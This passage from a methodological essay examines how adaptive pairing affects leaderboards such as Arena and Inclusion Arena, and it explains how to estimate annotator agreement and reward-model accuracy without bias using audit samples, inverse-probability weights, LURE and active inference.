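Arena's main protection against stretching is its number of votes. The average model had about 8,000 votes in January 2024, while the average essay in the adaptive GCSE exercise had 14.4 comparisons. The table shows how much luck remains at different numbers of comparisons, assuming all are near ties. Leaderboards usually report Elo points, a unit from chess. A difference of 400 points means a tenfold change in the odds, so one logit is about 174 points.

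| Comparisons per item | Typical error (logits) | Typical error (Elo points) | Usual range of win rates for an item that should win half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.53 | 93 | 24% to 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 11 | 47% to 53% |
| 8,000 | 0.02 | 4 | 49% to 51% |

Stretching starts when items that have done well by luck are paired with each other. After thousands of votes, luck has little effect on the scores, so the schedule has little to amplify. Pairs of models on Arena have also been compared directly much more often than pairs of essays are. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, so 240,000 votes average almost 200 per pair, whereas the adaptive GCSE exercise had about 1,080 judgements for 11,175 pairs.

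Extra sampling of leading models is also much milder than Swiss pairing. Suppose a site has 100 models and makes each of the ten leaders three times as likely to appear as each of the others. About 23% of a leader's opponents will be other leaders, compared with 9% under uniform sampling. The remaining 77% will be lower-ranked models, which still connect the leaders to the rest of the scale.

A leaderboard that pairs models much as e-scape paired portfolios is a stricter test of the argument. *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes such a leaderboard, which collects votes inside ordinary apps. By default it compares only models with close estimated ratings, with some preference for models that have had few comparisons. A new model first goes through a binary search, in which it is compared with a model from the middle of the ranking and the result determines which half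 to search next.

Wang and colleagues had 501,003 comparisons of about 50 models, or roughly 20,000 per model. Even if the platform compared only neighbours on the scale, each neighbouring pair would have about 10,000 comparisons. Random errors in the gaps would then add up to only about 0.14 logits between the top model and the bottom one. The same calculation for the adaptive GCSE exercise gives about 9 logits. The platform's error is probably somewhat larger than 0.14, because users can choose among several answers, and the software converts each choice into several comparisons that aren't independent.

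These calculations suggest that neither leaderboard's scale is stretched much overall, but there seems to be no published test of either. Arena could test its own by fitting a scale to only the votes from converted chats and comparing its width with the main scale's. This would resemble the all-against-all exercise with the GCSE essays if "randomly sampled" means every model is equally likely to appear. However, the converted chats have longer and harder questions, which could also change the width.

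### New models and small differences

Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, and at that point its score can easily be 10 or 20 points too high or too low. Most of its opponents have thousands of votes, so a new model's lucky results barely change their scores. These opponents act much like the fixed reference essays that Verhavert and colleagues used, so the effect of a lucky start should soon fade.

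This protection is weaker when a site adds several models at once and samples all of them more often. Arena added five models to its text leaderboard on 25 September 2026. If such models are often compared with each other while their scores are still uncertain, one model's chance wins or losses can affect another's score. The effect would be small unless these comparisons were very frequent, because every comparison with an established model helps to correct it.

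A small bias can still matter at the top, where models are close together. Suppose every model has 1,000 votes and the true scores across the whole leaderboard have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. The leaderboard's reliability is then about 0.98. But if the ten best models have a standard deviation of only 0.06 logits, about 10 points, the reliability among those ten is 0.47. An extra 10 points of spread would barely widen the whole scale, but it would double the apparent differences among the top ten.

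Leaderboards for single subjects use only some of the votes, so their rankings are less certain. Sargent and colleagues looked at Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 and found that the top model's plausible ranks ran from 1 to 29. The top five models averaged 27 plausible ranks each. Intervals this wide at least discourage readers from taking the order literally, which a single high SSR would not do.

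Sargent and colleagues also prove that a site must keep sampling some pairs at random to get valid rankings, unless it has an AI judge that predicts human votes perfectly. Their guarantees hold as the number of votes grows, so they don't establish how large the bias is for a model with a few hundred votes.

### The complaint about unequal sampling

The best-known criticism of Arena concerns which companies get the votes. Singh and colleagues studied 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. The highest daily sampling rate they found was 34%, for models from OpenAI or Google. That was about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. They also found that the site had quietly retired 205 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.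 Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as they disclose in the paper.

Arena replied that it samples the best models more often, whichever company makes them, to give users a better experience. It also disputed a claim that open-source models had only 8.8% of the data, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The gap seems to come from different definitions, since Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% and models with only open weights at 29.7%, or 38.6% together.

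Unequal sampling mainly affects precision. A model with ten times as many votes has a confidence interval about a third as wide, but having few votes doesn't raise or lower a model's score on average. Adaptive inflation would raise the scores of strong models and lower those of weak ones, whoever made them. Singh and colleagues recommend going back to the 2024 rule, an adaptive rule that favours pairs with few votes.

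They also complain that scores are inflated because companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The luckiest of many versions will usually have a score that is too high, even if every pairing is random. Arena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation for 50 identical versions gives about 14 points with 3,000 votes each and 25 points with 1,000.

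That choice doesn't affect votes cast after release, so the bias shrinks as they arrive. Arena now labels such a score preliminary until it has enough of these votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a company submits near-copies of a model to improve the rank of its best one.

Singh and colleagues also worry that companies with more Arena data can train on it. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% raised a model's win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence of how people vote on the live site. In any case, training on the data would change the model being measured, which is a separate problem from a distorted scale.

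### Swiss tournaments with an AI judge

If an AI judge ranks thousands of items with only a few comparisons each, the conditions are again like those in essay grading. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, compare 232 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, using only their titles and abstracts. They checked the results of two comparative methods against the human reviewers' scores.

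| | Elo | Swiss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Random, fixed in advance | Similar records so far |
| Comparisons per paper | 10 on average | 8 |
| What the score uses | Results and opponents' ratings | Wins, ties and losses only |
| Correlation with reviewers' scores | 0.410 | 0.080 |

The Swiss correlation is so low that it could be zero. But the two methods differ in scoring as well as pairing. The Swiss score ignores how strong a paper's opponents were. This stops strong opponents from stretching the scale, but it also loses much of the information, because Swiss pairing pushes win rates towards one half. The Swiss score also produces many ties. When Huang and Zhou ran 14 rounds on all 11,513 submissions, there were only 23 different scores, and 2,404 papers had the same score.

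Swiss pairing sometimes does about as well as Elo. On the full set of papers, Huang and Zhou chose each method's cut-off so that it rejected the same share as the reviewers' scores did. Agreement with the reviewers was then almost identical, with a kappa of 0.078 for Swiss and 0.079 for Elo, even though Elo used 25 comparisons per paper. When two other AI judges compared the 232 papers, neither method's correlation with the reviewers exceeded 0.14.

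Huang and Zhou calculated Elo ratings for the full set at 15 and at 25 comparisons per paper. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.811, which they took to mean that a substantial part of the variation depended on which comparisons were drawn. This correlation may overstate how stable the ratings were, because the 25 comparisons seem to include the first 15. If every verdict were a coin toss, win totals after 15 and 25 comparisons would still correlate at 0.77. Elo ratings would correlate less, at roughly 0.6, because they give more weight to recent results.

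Huang and Zhou say they have "no such diagnostic" for Swiss, so it is unknown whether a second tournament would rank the papers in the same order. If the order changed, the low correlation would probably be due to chance in the pairings. Otherwise, the cause would be something stable, such as the scoring method. A different order seems more likely, since verdicts from the same judge produced a correlation of 0.410 with Elo.

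Huang and Zhou didn't keep the individual verdicts, so nobody can fit a Bradley-Terry scale to the Swiss results, calculate its SSR or check whether that SSR would be inflated. The spread of the final scores can't answer the question either, because Huang and Zhou rescaled each set to run from 1 to 10, and random verdicts would have produced the same range.

As with the essay panels, a fair check needs a second tournament with its own random first round. For 232 papers and eight rounds, that takes only 928 more comparisons. High agreement between the two tournaments would still show only that the judge's ranking is stable, because the same model could make the same mistakes in both.

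AI judges can also make a scale too narrow. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR* that a judge that favors whichever answer comes first will seem less sensitive to quality than it is. If it picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time and most pairs are near ties, the fitted gaps shrink to about 36% of their real size. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results doesn't fix this. With such a judge, Swiss pairing could stretch a Bradley-Terry scale while position bias compressed it, so even a scale of about the right width could contain both errors.

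## Unbiased estimates of agreement and accuracy

An average over selected pairs is misleading because those pairs aren't typical of the pool. A team can avoid this by keeping a separate random sample of pairs, or correct for it afterwards if the software recorded each pair's probability of selection. These methods work for both annotator agreement and reward-model accuracy, but they don't correct a stretched scale, so checking SSR still requires the second panels and coin-flip tests described earlier.

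### An audit sample

The simplest design is an audit sample. Before selection begins, the team draws pairs at random from the pool and asks at least two people to label each one independently. The team doesn't use these pairs to train the reward model, tune its settings or select other pairs. Because the sample is random, simple averages over it estimate the pool's agreement and accuracy, however the other pairs are selected.

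For a share a measured on n pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( a(1 − a) / n )

With 400 pairs and an accuracy of 77.5%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way. Halving that margin takes 1,600 pairs. An agreement rate of 71% on the same 400 pairs has a margin of 4.4 points. The margin for chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is twice as wide, about 0.09, because kappa equals twice the agreement rate minus one when the answers are in random order.

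The second label also makes the accuracy estimate more precise. If half the pool is near ties and half is clear pairs, as in the earlier example, scoring the model against both annotators' labels reduces the margin of error from 4.1 points to 3.1. Using the same 800 labels on 800 different pairs would reduce it to 2.9, so labeling each pair twice to measure agreement makes the accuracy estimate only slightly less precise.

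Scoring two reward models on the same audit sample also measures the difference between them more precisely than scoring each on a separate sample. Suppose one model scores 75% and the other 72%, and they choose different answers on 10% of the pairs. The margin of error on the difference is 3.1 points if both models are scored on the same 400 pairs, compared with 6.1 points if each is scored on a separate sample of 400.

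The team must define the pool of answer pairs before sampling from it. In ActiveUltraFeedback, each prompt had 435 possible pairs. An audit could draw prompts at random and then two answers for each, but it should keep all other pairs from those prompts out of training. Otherwise the test may include answers from the training data. The annotators should come from the group that labels the training pairs, and they should see audit pairs mixed in with ordinary ones so that they don't take special care over the audit. If the prompts change or newer models start writing the answers, the team needs a new sample.

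### Weighting by selection probability

A team that has only selected pairs can still recover the pool averages, provided that the selection was random and every pair had a known, nonzero selection probability. Each result gets a weight of one divided by that probability:

estimate = sum of (weight × result) / sum of weights

In the 1,000-pair example, the near-tie rule chose 400 of the 500 near ties and 100 of the 500 clear pairs. Suppose it drew them at random, with a selection probability of 0.8 for every near tie and 0.2 for every clear pair. The weights are then 1.25 for near ties and 5 for clear pairs, so each labelled clear pair represents itself and four others.

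| | Near ties | Clear pairs | Unweighted average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | 400 | 100 | | |
| Weight | 1.25 | 5 | | |
| Weighted count | 500 | 500 | | |
| Perfect model's accuracy | 60% | 95% | 67% | 77.5% |
| Annotator agreement | 52% | 90.5% | 60% | 71% |

Unequal weights usually cost precision. Survey statisticians summarise the cost as an effective sample size:

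effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 3,125, or 320, so the 500 labels are about as precise as 320 random ones. This formula assumes that all results are equally noisy, which is true of some statistics, such as how often annotators choose the answer on the left. Accuracy loses much less precision, because results on near ties are noisier than results on clear pairs and the rule put most of its labels on near ties. The weighted accuracy is about as precise as it would be with 480 random labels.

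Dividing by the sum of the weights, rather than by the 1,000 pairs in the pool, makes the accuracy estimate much more precise. If the software decides independently whether to label each pair, it will label about 100 clear pairs, but the number could easily be 90 or 110. Each has a weight of 5, so dividing by 1,000 turns this variation into error, and the standard error of the estimate would be 4.6 points instead of 1.8. Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a slight bias, but it disappears as the sample grows.

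Measuring agreement requires two labels per pair, and some teams collect the second label for only part of the data. Each pair's weight must then account for both the decision to label it and the decision to get a second label. If the software labels a pair with probability 0.8 and then requests a second label with probability 0.25, the pair has a 0.2 chance of entering the agreement figure and needs a weight of 5. Statistics that compare every item with every other are also biased if researchers calculate them only from the selected labels. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) develops a related correction for them.

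### Why top-scoring pairs defeat the weights

Many selection rules always take the top-scoring pairs, with no randomness. Suppose the near-tie rule picks its 500 pairs this way and again gets 400 near ties and 100 clear pairs. Those pairs had a selection probability of 1, and the rest had 0. All the weights therefore equal 1, so weighting leaves accuracy at 67%.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that when a rule can never choose certain items, an estimate of the average loss over the pool leaves out whatever those items contribute. In the example, the perfect model's real error rate is 22.5%, of which the 500 unselected pairs contribute 6 points. Dividing the number of errors on the selected pairs by the size of the whole pool gives 16.5%, which is too low, while dividing by the 500 selected pairs gives 33%, which is too high. No weights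 can fix this, because the data contain no information about the unselected pairs.

Choosing a small share of the pairs at random solves the problem. Suppose the team labels the rule's top 450 pairs, 360 of them near ties, and draws the last 50 at random from the other 550. The top pairs get a weight of 1 and the random ones a weight of 11. The weighted accuracy again averages 77.5%, with a margin of about 5.6 points. The margin is fairly wide because 50 labels have to represent more than half the pool, but the team used only a tenth of its labels on random picks.

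For software that picks one pair at a time, Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing uniformly at random with a small probability and taking the top-scoring pair otherwise. Alternatively, the softmax function can turn the scores into probabilities that favour high-scoring pairs but give every pair a nonzero chance. The software has to record the probabilities as it draws, since a retrained model will score the pairs differently.

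### When each pick depends on earlier labels

The simple weights assume that the team fixed all the probabilities before labelling began. Query selection usually retrains the model after each batch, so the probabilities change with the labels. A pair the software picks 300th has had 299 earlier chances of being selected, so its probability at that step isn't its overall chance. Farquhar and colleagues point out that weighting each pick by its probability at that step, as if the picks were ordinary independent draws, gives a biased result.

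Their solution treats every step as a separate estimate of the whole pool's average. Let N be the number of pairs in the pool and q the probability of the pair just picked, among those still unlabelled. Then

estimate at one step = (sum of losses already known + new loss / q) / N

The known losses need no correction, and the new loss divided by q estimates the total loss for all the other pairs. For inaccuracy, the loss is 1 if the reward model contradicts the label and 0 if it matches. For disagreement, the loss is 1 if two annotators choose different answers and 0 if they choose the same one. Earlier labels can influence q in any way, because q is known before the software makes the next draw.

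A plain average of these estimates is unbiased, but it gives early picks too much influence. Farquhar and colleagues therefore combine them into a *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE, which averages the M observed losses after multiplying the loss of pick number m by

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1 / ((N − m + 1) q) − 1 )

Under random selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. When a team labels 500 of 1,000 pairs, the first pair's weight is about 0.75 if it was twice as likely to be picked as under random selection, and about 1.5 if it was half as likely. The weights get closer to 1 as the team labels more of the pool, and all reach 1 when it has labelled every pair.

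The estimator requires that every unlabelled pair has a nonzero chance of being selected at each step, and that the model under test hasn't learned from the labels used to test it, because weighting can't correct for memorisation. Memorisation doesn't affect estimates of annotator agreement, so a team can use the same labels to train a reward model and to estimate agreement. To estimate accuracy, it has to hold out a random subset of the selected pairs. If it held out a fifth of the 500 pairs in the example, the margin of error would be more than 8 points, and a separate audit sample would probably be a better use of labels.

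Farquhar and colleagues also tried the weights in training. The weights improved linear regression but could be useless or harmful for deep neural networks, where the bias from selection sometimes helps the model generalise. A team can reasonably train its reward model on unweighted labels and use the weights only for measurement.

### Choosing pairs for the test itself

So far, the weights only repair the effects of a selection made for training. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, choose test items on purpose so that they need fewer labels. They use the LURE weights and pick items in proportion to the loss they expect. For accuracy, this is

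q ∝ 1 − chance that the tested model's answer is correct

A second model, called a surrogate, estimates that chance. In one experiment with an image classifier, using the tested model as its own surrogate did worse than random sampling. A model may be very confident in some of its mistakes, and those items then get tiny sampling probabilities and enormous weights. With better surrogates, Kossen and colleagues needed only a quarter to a half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision.

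They also found that information gain, a popular rule for choosing which items to label for training, was a poor rule for choosing test items. A model learns little from items with inherently noisy labels, but those items still contribute to its measured loss. The same applies to near ties in preference data, so a test has to include them even though a good training rule may avoid them.

Noisy labels also change how strongly a test should favour difficult pairs. In the example pool, even a perfect model contradicts 40% of labels on near ties and 5% on clear pairs, so the formula above would make a near tie eight times as likely to be picked as a clear pair. When labels are few compared with the pool, sampling this way gives exactly the same precision as random sampling. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the expected loss with the square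 root of the expected squared loss. This lowers the ratio from 8 to 2.8, and the test then needs about 24% fewer labels than random sampling.

Their main contribution is to add cheap predictions to the LURE estimator. A second labeller, perhaps an AI judge, labels every pair in the pool. The researchers then replace each observed loss in the LURE average with

loss − λ × (loss according to the cheap label − average of that loss over the pool)

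The term in brackets averages zero over the pool, so subtracting it causes no bias for any fixed λ, however bad the cheap labels are. If they are good, they explain some of the variation and make the estimate more precise. Setting λ to zero gives LURE. Estimating λ from the data causes a small bias, which vanishes as more labels are collected.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also prove that their estimator and LURE have valid confidence intervals in large samples, provided that no unlabelled item's selection probability falls below a fixed fraction of 1/N. In tests with up to 500 labels, repeated 1,000 times, their estimator was usually more accurate than LURE and random sampling. On the two image datasets, random sampling was more accurate than LURE, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly.

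### Predictions for the unlabelled pairs

Active statistical inference reaches a similar estimator from survey statistics. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, start with a prediction f for every item and correct it wherever they have a label y:

estimate = average over the pool of [ f + (y − f) × labelled / π ]

Here "labelled" is 1 if the item has a label and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the item was selected. For reward-model accuracy, y is 1 if the model matches the annotator, and f is a prediction of y, for example from an AI judge.

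Suppose f is 0.9 and π is 0.2. The pair contributes 0.9 if nobody labels it, 1.4 if somebody labels it and the model matches the label, and −3.6 if somebody labels it and the model doesn't match. If the true chance of a match is p, these contributions average exactly p, as they would for any other prediction, so bad predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

The estimate is most precise when π is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error. Nobody knows the errors in advance, so Zrnic and Candès use the model's own uncertainty and mix in uniform sampling:

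π = (1 − τ) × uncertainty-based probability + τ × uniform probability

The uniform part guarantees that no pair has a tiny probability of being selected. They set τ to 0.5 when they had no earlier data to tune it on.

Their method has a batch version, in which the predictions and probabilities stay fixed throughout labelling, and a sequential version, in which the software goes through the pool in order and can update both after each label. The sequential estimate remains unbiased, but its confidence interval is valid only if the model and the selection rule gradually stabilize and no single item dominates the result.

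In a survey about the 2020 US election, active inference estimated approval of Joe Biden's political messaging with over 85% fewer labels than classical sampling, but only about 25% fewer than uniform sampling that used the same predictions. The predictions alone would therefore have reduced the number of labels by roughly 80%, so most of the reduction came from them rather than from choosing whom to ask.

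### When uncertainty scores are wrong

Later work deals mainly with poor uncertainty scores, which again put enormous weights on confident mistakes. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, keep the same estimator but choose how far to move from active towards uniform sampling:

π = (1 − ρ) × active probability + ρ × uniform probability

They pick the ρ with the smallest estimated variance, allowing for errors in that estimate. In large samples, the result is no worse than either active or uniform sampling, as long as they can estimate the best ρ accurately. On survey data with a badly trained model, active sampling did worse than uniform sampling, and the mixture beat both. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same weakness by learning a smooth rule that turns noisy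 uncertainty scores into probabilities.

The sequential method has another limitation, which is that it can't return to an item it has skipped. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) introduced Pro-Active Inference, which can choose any test question at each step, though it sometimes chose the same question twice. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, removed the repeats. At each step they estimate the pool average as

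( known labels + predictions for the rest + (y − f) / q ) / N

and then average over the steps. The probabilities and the predictions can both depend on earlier labels. The estimate is exactly unbiased at any sample size, and the intervals are valid in large samples if every remaining item keeps at least a fixed share of its uniform probability.

Wu and colleagues compared the method with the sequential version on seven datasets, and the method was more precise in the vast majority of tests. It beat uniform sampling on only five of the seven datasets, and even that comparison favors the method, because the uniform baseline divides by the planned number of labels instead of the actual number. This adds the same kind of avoidable error described above for weighted averages. For a true value of 77.5%, the baseline would have 4.4 times the variance of a plain average.

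Wu and colleagues excluded an eighth dataset, on credit card fraud, because the confidence intervals were unreliable. Only 223 of its 142,404 transactions were fraudulent, and the initial model gave 39 of those a fraud probability below 1%. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 64.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for uniform sampling. They suspect that when a sample missed the frauds the model had confidently misjudged, both the estimate and its margin of error could be too small. The same could happen to a team estimating how often its reward model prefers a dangerous answer, if such cases are rare and the predictor gives them a low probability.

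### How much preference data can gain

The study closest to preference data is also one of the most encouraging. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For a typical error of 5 points, their active method needed about 40% of the usual budget. A simple scheme that sent a fixed share of pairs to the expensive judge, chosen at random, did nearly as well. The best share for such a scheme is

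share = √( cost ratio × E / (V − E) )

where the cost ratio is the cheap judge's cost divided by the expensive one's, E is the cheap judge's mean squared error, and V is the variance of the expensive labels.

But both judges were language models, and the expensive label was the majority of ten verdicts. Single human votes are much noisier, and no predictor can remove that noise. In the example pool, the perfect model's results have a variance of 0.174, and 0.144 of that comes from chance in the annotators' choices. So even free predictions that gave the exact probability for every pair would save only 18% of the labels under random sampling. Choosing pairs optimally as well would raise the saving to 28%. If the predictions came from a judge that costs 1% as much as a person, the best share to send to people would be 22%, and the fixed-share scheme would cut the total cost by only about 10%.

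For a large project that measures accuracy against single human votes, these savings may not justify the extra machinery. They should be larger if each test label combines many votes, or if labels are very expensive. Teams that choose an adaptive method need one that allows for it:

| Method | Can probabilities depend on earlier labels? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Simple inverse weights | No | Every pair has a known, nonzero probability |
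| LURE | Yes | Every unlabelled pair can still be picked |
| LURE with cheap predictions | Yes | The same, and λ is fixed for exact unbiasedness |
| Active inference, batch | No | Predictions are also fixed in advance |
| Active inference, sequential | Yes | For valid intervals, the model and rule settle down |
| Pro-Active Inference | Yes | Every remaining pair keeps a share of its uniform probability |

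Checking the result after each batch and stopping when it looks good favours lucky results, as does stopping essay judging at a target SSR. None of the methods above automatically corrects for this. *CELEUS* (2026) and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) address the problem for adaptive tests of language models with intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops.

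### The cost of an audit and the choice of population

One objection to audits is that they use labels that could have improved the reward model. For a project with 60,000 comparisons, an audit of 400 pairs with two labels each adds only about 1.3% more labels. The team can also reuse the sample to audit later models, as long as it doesn't tune those models on the sample. The objection is much stronger for a very small project. Zhou and Biyik's control tasks used at most 60 comparisons each, so an audit of 400 pairs would be far larger than the training data. Such a team could label 100 pairs and accept a margin of 8 points, or include some random picks in its selection and use weights.

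A more fundamental objection is that a random sample estimates average accuracy over the pool, which may not be what a developer needs. Users may hardly notice errors on easy pairs, and she may care most about close calls or questions about medicine. But accuracy on the pairs the selection rule picked isn't a good substitute, because the mix of pairs depends on the model's mistakes and changes whenever she retrains the model.

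Stratified reporting deals with this better. The developer divides the pool into strata using information available before labelling, such as the topic or the gap predicted by a separate model. She then samples at random within each stratum and reports each result along with the stratum's share of the pool. In the example, an audit with 200 pairs from each stratum would give 60% on near ties, with a margin of 7 points, and 95% on clear pairs, with a margin of 3. Readers can then weight these results by the mix of pairs they expect. The combined figure would be 88% for a reader who expects 20% near ties and 67% for one who expects 80%.

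Rare but important groups need extra labels. If medical questions make up 2% of the pool, a random audit of 400 pairs will contain about eight. The developer can draw 200 medical pairs instead and still weight them as 2% of the overall average. This also protects against the failure in the fraud data, as long as most of the dangerous cases fall in a group she defined. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues note that their estimator can also be used within each group.

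Strata shouldn't depend on the labels that the developer uses for the score. If she wants separate results for pairs that people agree on and pairs that they disagree on, one set of annotators can define the strata and another can supply the labels for the score.

### What a paper should report

- The population that each agreement or accuracy figure describes, and how the researchers drew the pairs from it.
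- The selection rule, including any random share, with the selection probability of every labelled pair.
- Annotator agreement before anyone removed pairs, ties, labels or annotators, and again afterwards if the paper uses the filtered data.
- Reward-model accuracy on an audit sample or with weights, next to annotator agreement on the same pairs, and whether the test labels are single votes or majorities.
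- Margins of error, the number of labels and, for weighted estimates, the effective sample size and the largest weight.
- Results for each stratum, with its share of the pool.
- Any use of the test labels for training, tuning, selecting pairs or deciding when to stop.
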